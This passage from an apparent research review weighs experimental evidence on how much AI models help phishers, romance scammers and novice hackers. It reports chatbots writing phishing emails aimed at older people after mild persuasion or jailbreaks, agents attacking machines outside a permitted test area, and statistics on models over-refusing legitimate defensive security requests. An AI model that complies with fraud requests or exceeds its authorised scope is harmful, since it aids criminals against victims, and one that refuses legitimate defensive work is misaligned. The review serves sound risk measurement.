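A model can help a fraudster by writing well or by using facts about the victim. The Braunschweig trial suggests that good writing alone added little. GPT-4o's generic message did slightly better than the human one among staff with public information (6.8% against 4.9%) and slightly worse among those without (3.2% against 4.0%). The two messages had different subjects, and staff may have recognised the human one because it resembled earlier training emails.

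But the people who wrote the human message were fluent, as were Heiding and colleagues' experts, so a large gain from fluency was unlikely in either case. A criminal who writes poor English could gain much more. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people with weak English write the lures, once with a model and once with whatever they use now.

Personal information has a clearer effect, though a smaller one than is often assumed. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the AI based each message on the recipient's work, while the experts sent everyone the same offer of a research post. In both cases, 54% of recipients clicked the link. Recipients did notice the personal details, which about 40% of survey answers in the AI groups mentioned as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The experts apparently only needed to know that the recipients were students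 and researchers to write an equally effective message.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, measured the effect of personal detail in finer steps. They asked 180 American workers for their job title, duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to the workplace, the person's name and all of their answers. Each step up raised the average rating for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds that someone would say they'd open the link by 28%.

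Going from the lowest level to the highest therefore added about 7 points and doubled the odds. For example, if 20% of people would open the link at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest. The participants knew that every message was fake, so these figures describe stated intentions rather than behaviour in a real inbox.

The participants' explanations show why the gain was modest. Details that matched their daily routines made a message more believable, but vague or wrong details exposed it as fake, as did a request that came through an unusual channel. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so errors should have been rarer than they would be for a criminal who relies on a web search.

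GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model in 2024 but was far below the frontier by the time this study appeared. The size of the effect might differ with a model better at judging which details to leave out.

Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written phishing emails based on social-media posts as more realistic than real phishing emails (4.17 versus 3.77 on average). The two sets differed in both fluency and personal content, so either or both could explain the gap. Among the 35 AI emails, however, the more personal ones tended to arouse less suspicion.

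### Older adults

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on older people, whom fraudsters often target. They recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three emails over a few days. Twelve people (11%) clicked, or about one click for every 22 emails.

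The 91 emails from Meta's models got eight of the clicks, the 83 from xAI's Grok got three, and the 22 from Claude got one. None of the 73 emails from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models got any. These counts don't show which model is most persuasive, because the emails also used different stories, and one tempting offer could account for most of the clicks. They do suggest that a scammer doesn't need the best model, since Meta's models trailed the leaders in 2025. The researchers give exact model versions only for a separate test of which chatbots refused to write such emails, but any model available at the time is below the frontier now.

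The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the older volunteers more likely to click. Their 11% click rate also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than the students who clicked 54% of the time. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within days, which Heiding and Lermen think made them more cautious. The offers they received were also different, and far less personal than an invitation based on someone's own research.

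### Romance scams

Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation, which an experiment with a single email can't capture. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, mostly from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked.

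The work has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then chat with the rest for weeks or months, following scripts and playing an invented character. Once a victim trusts the character, a senior colleague takes over the conversation and extracts the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% included managers and the people who handled money laundering, technical systems and the final stage.

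This is the closest thing to a measurement of *s*, the share of labour that goes into writing. If all of the 87% were writing and a model did all of it, the division could run at most 7.7 times as much fraud, using the formula 1/(1 − *s*). The real limit is lower because the same workers also set up fake profiles and occasionally appear in video calls, and because they couldn't all move into the final stage, which managers reserve for their most skilled people. The 87% figure comes from a single division, though insiders elsewhere described the same split between junior and senior work.

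Scam workers already use models for part of the job. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, polished their own drafts to sound like someone else, such as an upper-class professional, and translated messages, adapting the tone as well as the language. A few operations were trying out software that let one worker keep up several chats at once. Nobody reported a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders gave cost as the main reason, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Forced labour is about as cheap as human work gets, but model prices are falling so fast that it may not stay cheaper for long.

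To test whether a model could do the job alone, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was software that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write messages and GPT-4o to keep track of the conversation. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the humans persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

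Several features of the experiment favoured the AI. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their ordinary duties, whereas a compound worker has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The AI also recommended a productivity tool, while the human recommended a puzzle game. Some people may have preferred the tool, which could matter because the difference in results was six people.

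The volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener. Part of its success may therefore come from constant attention more than from skill at manipulation. That would still be useful to a gang whose workers handle dozens of conversations at once.

The experiment also skipped the hardest part of the early stage, which is getting a stranger to reply and keep replying. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, while most real targets ignore a stranger's message or soon stop replying. Installing a free app is also a small favour compared with sending one's savings. The result is mainly evidence that a model can keep up a convincing friendship for a week.

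Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the frontier when it came out in February 2025. Cheap models have since caught up with that generation on general benchmarks, but that doesn't mean they are equally pleasant to talk to. The researchers also had to build a lot of software around the model, because an ordinary chatbot answers instantly, never starts a conversation and loses track of what day it is. A gang would need someone who could build similar software, though the larger gangs already employ AI specialists.

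### Languages other than English

The case for a large uplift is strongest where a criminal doesn't speak the victim's language, but these experiments provide little direct evidence about that situation. Heiding and Lermen worked only in English. In Braunschweig, the generic survey invitation was in both English and German, and the software estimated which of the two each employee preferred before generating a personal email. The result shows that small open-weight models can produce working lures for a bilingual workplace. Because Czybik and colleagues report the clicks for both languages together, it doesn't show whether the lures worked equally well in each.

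Insiders at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT let them approach victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian with what they considered native-level fluency. Some workers ran text through translation software first and then asked the model to rewrite it in a suitable style, which suggests that they found the software's output inadequate for a long personal conversation. These workers have daily experience of such conversations, but they can't easily tell how their Arabic, for example, sounds to a native speaker, and they had no measure of how many more victims the rewriting brought in.

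A direct test would produce three versions of one lure in the target language, using ordinary translation software for the first, a language model for the second and a native speaker for the third. Researchers would send these at random to similar people and compare click rates. The difference between the first two would be the model's uplift, and the third would show how much room was left for improvement. The uplift might well be close to zero for a short bank notice and larger in a conversation, though testing a conversation would require following it for days, as the WhatsApp experiment did.

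Ratings by native speakers would be cheaper to collect than clicks, but they measure something slightly different. A reader asked to judge a text looks for mistakes that someone going through a crowded inbox would miss. A small grammar mistake could therefore lower a message's rating by several points but hardly reduce the number of clicks.

### What a click measures

The way researchers find participants can raise or lower click rates. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up for targeted emails and told the researchers what they worked on, so they expected messages about their field. That probably raised click rates more for the tailored messages than for the control. But only 60 of the 101 either claimed their reward within a week or clicked, and some of the rest may never have opened the email, which would have lowered the rates. The staff in Braunschweig hadn't volunteered and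 couldn't opt out, but the university had announced the exercise a week before the first lures went out and told them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues reasonably regard their rates as a lower bound for similar staff who had no warning.

Criminals also have to get past spam filters, which researchers usually switch off or work around. The university in Braunschweig let all the test emails through. The team found that its commercial filter would have flagged only 1 of the 3,949 messages. Filters may still be useful against AI-written lures. The researchers used new sender addresses with no history of abuse, and they note that a filter could have recognised the sender names once someone had spotted the campaign.

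No one in these experiments lost money. After clicking, a real victim still has to type in a password or approve a payment, and the criminal has to get past any second login check and the bank. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired doctor of 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Heiding and colleagues' profit estimates use click-to-payment rates from legitimate marketing, which run from 0.6% to 7.9%, a thirteenfold range, so a difference of a few percentage points in click rates matters little by comparison.

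More clicks don't always bring proportionally more victims. Many people will open a link about a research project out of curiosity, and most of them may leave as soon as the page asks for a password. So, as Herley's argument implies, a message that doubles the clicks might raise the number of payments by much less. But payments could also more than double if a personal message makes people trust the sender enough to enter their password. To find out, researchers would have to count how many people enter a password on the fake page.

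Clicks are the wrong measure for some of the costliest frauds, such as business email compromise. That fraud succeeds when an employee changes the payment details without phoning the supplier to check, which depends on the firm's accounting rules as much as on how well the email is written.

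## Experiments on people who use AI for scripts and hacking tasks

Experiments on technical tasks can measure success more directly than those on phishing, because it is easier to check whether a script works than whether a phishing message would have cost anyone money. Most of the technical experiments use *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which players break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text that proves they got in. Researchers give some players an AI model, leave the rest to search the internet, and compare how far each group gets.

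Meta ran an early trial of this kind on Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on one challenge without the model and then an hour on a similar one with it. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer. No novice finished every phase. Results varied so much from person to person that neither the novices' gain nor the experts' drop was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced either.

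Everyone did the unaided hour first, so practice may have made the model look more helpful than it was. But some people had meetings to get to if the second hour overran, which may have made it look less helpful. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only a large effect, so the trial could have missed a moderate one.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in May 2026. RAND assigned half of the 157 participants to use AI tools and half to work without them. It wanted to study people less skilled than expert hackers, so it compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

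The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete operation. They covered network operations, taking control of an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Participants with AI used it as a chatbot, asking questions and acting on the answers themselves. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of these were among the best available in 2025, but all are now below the frontier. A small, cheap model has since roughly matched o3 on Epoch AI's index, so the trial is useful evidence of what today's cheap models might add when people use them the same way.

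In most comparisons, RAND found no statistically significant increase in how many people completed a whole chain with AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

The trial was too small to show whether an 18-point gain was real. If novices made up half the participants, about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. The margin of error on the difference between them would be around 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points. The contrast between novices and technical participants is even less certain. The results on the harder chains are more informative, because any help the chatbots gave there was clearly too little for people to finish.

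Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain, which is why RAND describes their gain as mainly "onboarding" uplift. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so if AI helped some weaker novices to finish slowly, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed and hidden part of the benefit.

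Refusals also made participants less efficient, according to RAND. Half of the people with AI had a model decline to answer at some point, and a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people, then needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial had no comparison group using a model that seldom refused, so it doesn't show how much more participants would have achieved with fewer refusals.

### The same challenges with an AI agent

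Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which came to a very different conclusion. This study gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code is an *agent*, software that lets a model run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had worked for up to eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges.

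The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what both novices and technical users had failed to do a few months earlier.

No novices took part in this second study, so it is strictly a test of an AI system, but unlike most such tests, it includes a record of how people did on the same tasks without AI. On the harder challenges, those people had almost no success, while the agent had complete success. A beginner might write worse instructions than a RAND researcher or fail to notice a stalled process, but that probably wouldn't cancel out so large a difference. The agent's times and costs are less certain because, in one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system.

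Three things had changed since the trial: the models were newer, they could act on the target system directly, and people no longer did most of the work. With a chatbot, a novice has to type each command, recognise the part of the output that matters, describe it to the model and judge whether the answer makes sense. A mistake at any step can end the attempt. An agent can detect its own errors and try again. To separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting them act, RAND would have had to test the 2025 models as agents, or give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

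Other tests suggest both mattered. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power a model could use on an attempt, its performance rose by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. An agent can therefore benefit from working on a problem for much longer than a person would keep typing into a chat window.

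The models also improved within a year. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* summarises two rounds of tests by the security company Forescout. In the earlier round, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). In the 2026 round, every model from that year completed both research tasks, and half produced a simple exploit without help.

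Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were close to the frontier when RAND tested them. Both were on general sale, unlike Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos. By December 2026 the frontier had moved well beyond them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

Downloadable models have probably reached the level of the agents in RAND's second study too. AISI estimates that they trail frontier models by four to seven months in hacking ability, which would mean they reached that level between August and November 2026, counting from April. In Forescout's tests, only Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 completed the harder exploit task. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported in August that researchers were increasingly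 worried about cheaper models.

### Skilled testers with a cheap agent

RAND's challenges were self-contained puzzles. A company network is larger and less orderly, and an intruder has to decide which of many possible openings to spend time on. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied this with 40 *penetration testers*, people who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly chose which member of each pair would have AI. Most of the testers had a record of sustained independent work, so the results below are not about beginners.

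The testers with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a below-frontier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers picked it partly because it would help with authorised testing without frequent interruptions from its safeguards. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of a practice network, which had an outer zone open to the internet and three internal networks behind a firewall. Independent experts scored each weakness a tester demonstrated, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a target. The researchers also ran the agent once without human guidance.

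| Result | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses demonstrated | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal networks | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked targets outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, a result that would almost never happen by chance. Using the model cost roughly $7.50 for the day, about 5% of what the researchers paid each participant.

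Getting into the internal networks matters more to an intruder than the score, because a company keeps most of what is worth stealing there. The AI group got in more than four times as often as the unaided group. Those who got in demonstrated weaknesses on about eight machines on average, whether or not they had AI. Only three unaided people got in, so that similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the agent mainly helped more people get past the first serious barrier.

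The agent working alone scored well by finding many weaknesses in the outer zone, but it then kept working on one web application that led no further. A participant who had started on the same application told their agent to try another and got in. People intervened about every eight or nine minutes on average, most often to choose the next step. Their persistence could matter as much as their knowledge. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester ordered a wider search, which found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

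Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that people and agents together can get further than either alone. The evidence about the agent alone is thin because it comes from a single run. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get into the internal networks, so an agent that was just as good on its own would fail in about a third of its runs, and this may have been one of them. Repeating the run 20 times would have been a fairer comparison and, at these prices, inexpensive.

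The agent also narrowed the range of entry points people used. Of the 13 testers who got in with its help, 12 used the same one. Two of the unaided testers got in through a gateway that nobody in the AI group managed to exploit. If many criminals rely on the same model, they may tend to attack in similar ways, which would help defenders decide what to fix first.

Experts rejected 25.5% of the weaknesses that the AI group reported, because the evidence didn't support them or they duplicated others. The unaided group's figures imply a rate of about 19%, so AI led to many more reports, with a modestly higher share rejected. A criminal wastes some time on a false lead but doesn't have to defend it to a client. A criminal also has no permitted area to stay within, although an agent that attacks machines indiscriminately may attract attention sooner.

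The study measures uplift over having no AI, but most testers now work with AI. In a survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, mostly in China, the same researchers found that 95% had used a language model for it in the past year. Over half of those users mainly relied on general coding agents, and only 9% on chatbots. Compared with a rival who already uses another agent, a skilled intruder would gain less from this one than the table suggests.

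### Novices and simple scripts

Everyday cybercrime is less ambitious than attacking a company network. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied "script kiddies", slang for unskilled attackers who rely on code written by others. The researchers designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt with few resources, covering five tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They divided each task into steps, which experts confirmed were feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, working either with code written by mid-2025 language models or with the internet alone.

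Those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those without it, with a plausible range from 0.16 to 1.71 steps. They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small experiment, gave a weaker result. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen attempt with AI code would beat one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The plausible range was 46% to 72%, so the effect could be zero based on this analysis alone.

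Completing an extra step may not help a criminal much. A program that gathers files but can't send them anywhere earns the criminal nothing, even though most of its steps are complete. An extra step matters most when it is the last one needed or when it shows a beginner what to look up next.

Weaker participants appeared to benefit most. Among people who did tasks under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of that gain may be due to chance, because people who do badly on one task through bad luck often do better on the next. But RAND's novices also tended to benefit most, as did beginners in an experiment on reading code.

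### Reading unfamiliar code

A criminal who wants to adapt an off-the-shelf script or fix a broken one first has to understand someone else's code. The most relevant controlled experiments concern a harder version of this task, *reverse engineering*, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

Researchers at EURECOM, a French research institute, and two universities recruited 24 novices and 24 experts for one such experiment. Each analysed one program with an AI assistant and another without it. The researchers scored how many important points people understood and divided the score by the time taken. AI raised this rate by about 98% for novices, which brought them up to the experts' speed. The experts showed no significant overall gain. With AI, they recognised standard algorithms two to three times as fast, but they often spent the time they saved on the unusual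 parts of the program.

In about a fifth of sessions, participants also pursued nonexistent flaws that the model had suggested, and they spent up to twice as long on those parts of the code. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities was the only use associated with poorer understanding. People who asked for a summary when they first opened a piece of code and then worked through it themselves did best.

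In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine AI models working alone and scored the models on the same seven points. Results varied widely among the below-frontier models.

| Who analysed the program | Server program (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
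| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight, one graphics card) | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight, one graphics card) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open-weight, several cards) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, data-centre hardware) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the best people. They took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the best people took 75 minutes on the server program and 47 on the file manager. Most models that a criminal could run on a home computer or a few rented graphics cards did much worse. They sometimes barely examined the program and then invented a complete report on it, which would mislead a beginner. This happened in 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, and only with open-weight models.

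The smaller models struggled to navigate the program as well as to understand it. In the main test, each model had to request pieces of code through 61 tools. When Doria and colleagues instead supplied a readable reconstruction of the whole program at once, Gemma 4's score on the server program rose from 3.2 to 6.8, level with the best human participants. Open-weight models as a group gained 2.7 points on that program and 1.4 on the file manager, while the closed models' gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

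That easier condition is closer to the ordinary criminal's task, because commodity scripts usually come as readable source code and are often short enough to paste whole into a chatbot. The main test may therefore considerably understate how well small models can explain scripts.

Understanding code is only part of debugging, and there is less direct evidence on the rest. EURECOM's researchers compare their results with a trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own open-source projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. They lost much of that time checking and correcting the models' output. But those programmers knew their code well, whereas someone trying to fix a stranger's script starts with much less knowledge and has more to gain from even an imperfect explanation. The tools have also improved a lot since then.

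### Who gains most

Beginners gained most in the experiments on short tasks, but a large hacking contest showed the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on NeuroGrid, a competition on the training platform Hack The Box that compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The agents helped experienced teams a great deal, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Users of criminal forums also say that AI coding tools are more useful to people who can already program.

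The contest was not a randomised trial, because teams registered as either human-only or AI teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The two kinds may therefore have differed in skill or effort from the start, but the difference in the tasks could still explain much of the disagreement. In a short exercise, a beginner mostly lacks facts that a model can supply, such as what a command does or which algorithm a program uses. An expert already knows them and has little to gain. Over a three-day contest or an eight-hour intrusion, someone has to notice when the agent is wasting time or reporting something false, which is easier with experience.

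If so, skilled users' advantage should shrink as agents need less supervision. RAND's second study suggests this happens on self-contained challenges. The penetration testers intervened constantly, which suggests that supervision still mattered on a larger network in late 2026, at least with a cheap model.

### From practice targets to crime

Volunteers have less reason to persist than criminals. They receive a fixed payment or none, and nothing happens to them if they give up. A criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars might keep trying for weeks, with or without a model. If people in RAND's control group had been that determined, more of them might have got past the opening questions, and the onboarding uplift would have been smaller. But many would-be criminals also lose interest early, and a patient explanation from a model could keep them from quitting.

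Time limits have a similar effect. Participants had an hour in Meta's trial and eight hours in RAND's. That is enough to compare how quickly they made progress, but some who failed would have succeeded with another week. If people had longer, a model might raise the number who succeed by less than the trials suggest, while still saving all of them time.

Practice targets are easier than real ones in some ways, because their designers guarantee that a way in exists and usually nobody is watching for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond, and note that AI may be helping defenders too. Still, they think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

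In another respect, criminals have an easier task than volunteers, because they can choose their victims. Suppose that an intruder gets into 15% of networks unaided and 65% with an agent, as in the penetration-testing study, and that attempts are independent. An intruder who needs only one success and tries ten networks has about an 80% chance without the agent and is almost certain to succeed with it, so the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 20. An intruder who wants as many victims as possible still gets more than four times as many with the agent from the same number of attempts.

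The biggest difference is that control groups in these trials could search the internet, while a real criminal can also buy a finished tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner needs 40 hours to write a working password stealer with a search engine and 10 hours with a model, but could rent one for $100 and set it up in an hour. A trial would record a saving of 30 hours. Compared with renting, using the model saves $100 but takes nine more hours, so it is worthwhile only for a beginner who values an hour at less than about $11. AI companies do find requests for malware when they investigate accounts, so some people evidently prefer to try writing it with a model.

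They may have good reasons. Sellers cheat their customers, purchases leave records that police can find, and security software gets updated to detect tools that many criminals share. Rented tools also break or don't fit the job. A buyer who can't program then has to wait for the seller or pay someone else, whereas a model can often explain the error message immediately. Compared with what beginners can already get on the market, models probably help them more with repairing and adapting tools than with writing standard ones from scratch. None of these trials included a group that could buy its tools, so the size of models' advantage over the market remains unmeasured.

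## Tests of what a model adds when it refuses less

None of the experiments on hacking tasks compared a model that refuses with one that seldom does, so they can't show how much difference refusals make. The question matters because models that refuse less are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 11,000 of them on a single model-sharing site.

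### Three comparisons

A reduced-refusal model's help to criminals can be compared with having no model, with the same model when it still refuses, or with a stronger model that refuses, such as a leading company's chatbot. People often quote evidence from one comparison as if it settled another. Comparing the model with no model measures everything it can do, including work that an ordinary chatbot would have done without objecting. Only a comparison with the same model when it still refuses isolates the effect of refusals.

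A simple formula shows how the answers come apart. It is an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented. Suppose a criminal can use both a guarded model, which refuses some requests, and a reduced-refusal version that is otherwise just as good. The second model helps only with the tasks that the first one refuses. Without it, the criminal would do those tasks by the baseline method, such as translation software or a bought tool. So the gain is

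*r* × (*s* − *b*)

where *r* is the share of tasks the guarded model refuses, *s* is the reduced-refusal model's success rate on those tasks, and *b* is the baseline's success rate on them.

If the guarded model refuses 10% of translation requests, the reduced-refusal model succeeds 90% of the time, and translation software succeeds 60% of the time, the gain is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.03, or three more good translations per hundred requests. If the guarded model refuses 90% of requests for openly malicious code, the reduced-refusal model succeeds 50% of the time, and the alternative succeeds 40% of the time, the gain is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.09, or nine more successes per hundred requests.

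| Task | Refused (*r*) | Success without refusals (*s*) | Baseline (*b*) | Gain over no model | Gain over the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Openly malicious code | 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A model that refuses less helps three times as much with translation as with malicious code, compared with having no model. But it adds more help with malicious code than with translation if the criminal could otherwise use the guarded model, which already supplies nine-tenths of the help with translation.

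Removing refusals helps least with innocent-looking tasks, because models rarely refuse them and the gain can't exceed *r*. If a chatbot refuses one in a hundred requests to polish a business email, removing its refusals can improve at most one email in a hundred, however good the model is. The gain could be larger for malicious code, but criminals can often buy or copy it, which raises *b*. The gain can be large only for tasks that models usually refuse and that criminals can't easily do another way.

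*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) supports the idea that refusals depend on what a request resembles. It found that models refused 34.3% of legitimate requests from people defending computer systems when the requests were about analysing malware, and 43.8% when they were about hardening a system against attack. They refused none about analysing logs. A request's similarity in meaning to harmful content predicted refusals well, but the presence of particular terms associated with attacks predicted them little better than chance. Models should therefore refuse few requests from criminals that resemble bookkeeping.

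The comparison with a stronger model depends on whether the criminal can use both. A criminal with access to both will give the stronger model every request it accepts, so the formula still holds. A criminal who has to choose one may do better with the stronger model, even though it refuses some requests. Suppose it refuses 10% of requests and translates 95% of the rest correctly. If the criminal uses translation software for the refused requests, 91.5% of all the translations will be correct, compared with 90% from the weaker model, which never refuses.

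The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss solved 42.2% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, which involve exploiting known flaws in web applications. GPT-5 solved 65.6%. If refused tasks yielded nothing and refusals fell equally on easy and hard tasks, GPT-5 would have to refuse more than about 36% of them before gpt-oss became the better choice for a criminal.

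### How often models comply

In 2025 Reuters reporters asked six popular chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. According to their article, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), the chatbots mostly refused requests that were plainly fraudulent, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. They were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then complied with the identical request a few minutes later. Gemini refused one journalist but helped another with a similar request on the same day. Four of the six also wrote fake tax demands and bank alerts.

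The reporters showed that refusals fail, but didn't count how often. Heiding and Lermen, who worked with Reuters, tested six models more systematically, using 40 prompts that ranged from blunt requests to attempts to get around refusals. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the prompts in at least one of four categories, though each category had only ten prompts. Another AI model scored the responses and counted any phishing email as compliance, even one with a warning. Because the test measured willingness to comply, it provides little evidence about the quality of the emails.

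A first refusal matters less to a criminal than whether the model still refuses after a few minutes' effort. In the malicious code example, suppose the criminal eventually gets past four of every five refusals without loss of quality. The share of tasks that stay refused then drops from 90% to 18%, and the gain from a reduced-refusal model from 0.09 to about 0.02. A reduced-refusal model also saves the criminal the time spent arguing with the model. The formula doesn't include this time, but arguing slowed some of RAND's volunteers.

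Some small downloadable models rarely refuse phishing requests. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested open-weight models on 800 such requests, split equally among fake websites, emails, text messages and voice calls. Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in 2024, gave a substantive response to 98.5% of the email requests, and its success rate at producing ready-to-send emails was 89%. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a success rate of 85.5% for emails but only 44.5% for text messages. Several models could correctly label a request as phishing but still fulfilled it. Phi-3 refuses so few phishing requests that an "uncensored" version could add very little.

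Models also differ in how well their refusals withstand a jailbreak. In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models with a common jailbreaking technique. The most secure, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Because the test used a jailbreak, these figures don't show how often DeepSeek's models would have helped someone who simply asked.

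GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, did much better on a similar test. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an explicitly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits for known flaws in browser software, where the request stated no such purpose. The same model can therefore have a very high *r* or an *r* of zero, depending on how openly the user states their aim.

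Other tests of recent open-weight models also found that safeguards did little to block technical work. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but that safeguards hardly impeded the evaluations.

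The researchers chose requests that were either openly criminal or purely technical. Fraudsters also do plenty of work that is neither, such as translating a reply or finding out why a web form has stopped working. Nobody has published refusal rates for a realistic sample of that work. Models probably refuse few such requests, so one that refuses less would add little, but the evidence is indirect.

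### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Getting a model to answer is of little use if the answer is wrong. Researchers find it hard to check the accuracy of answers to harmful requests, because this takes expertise and there is often no unguarded version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers against known solutions.

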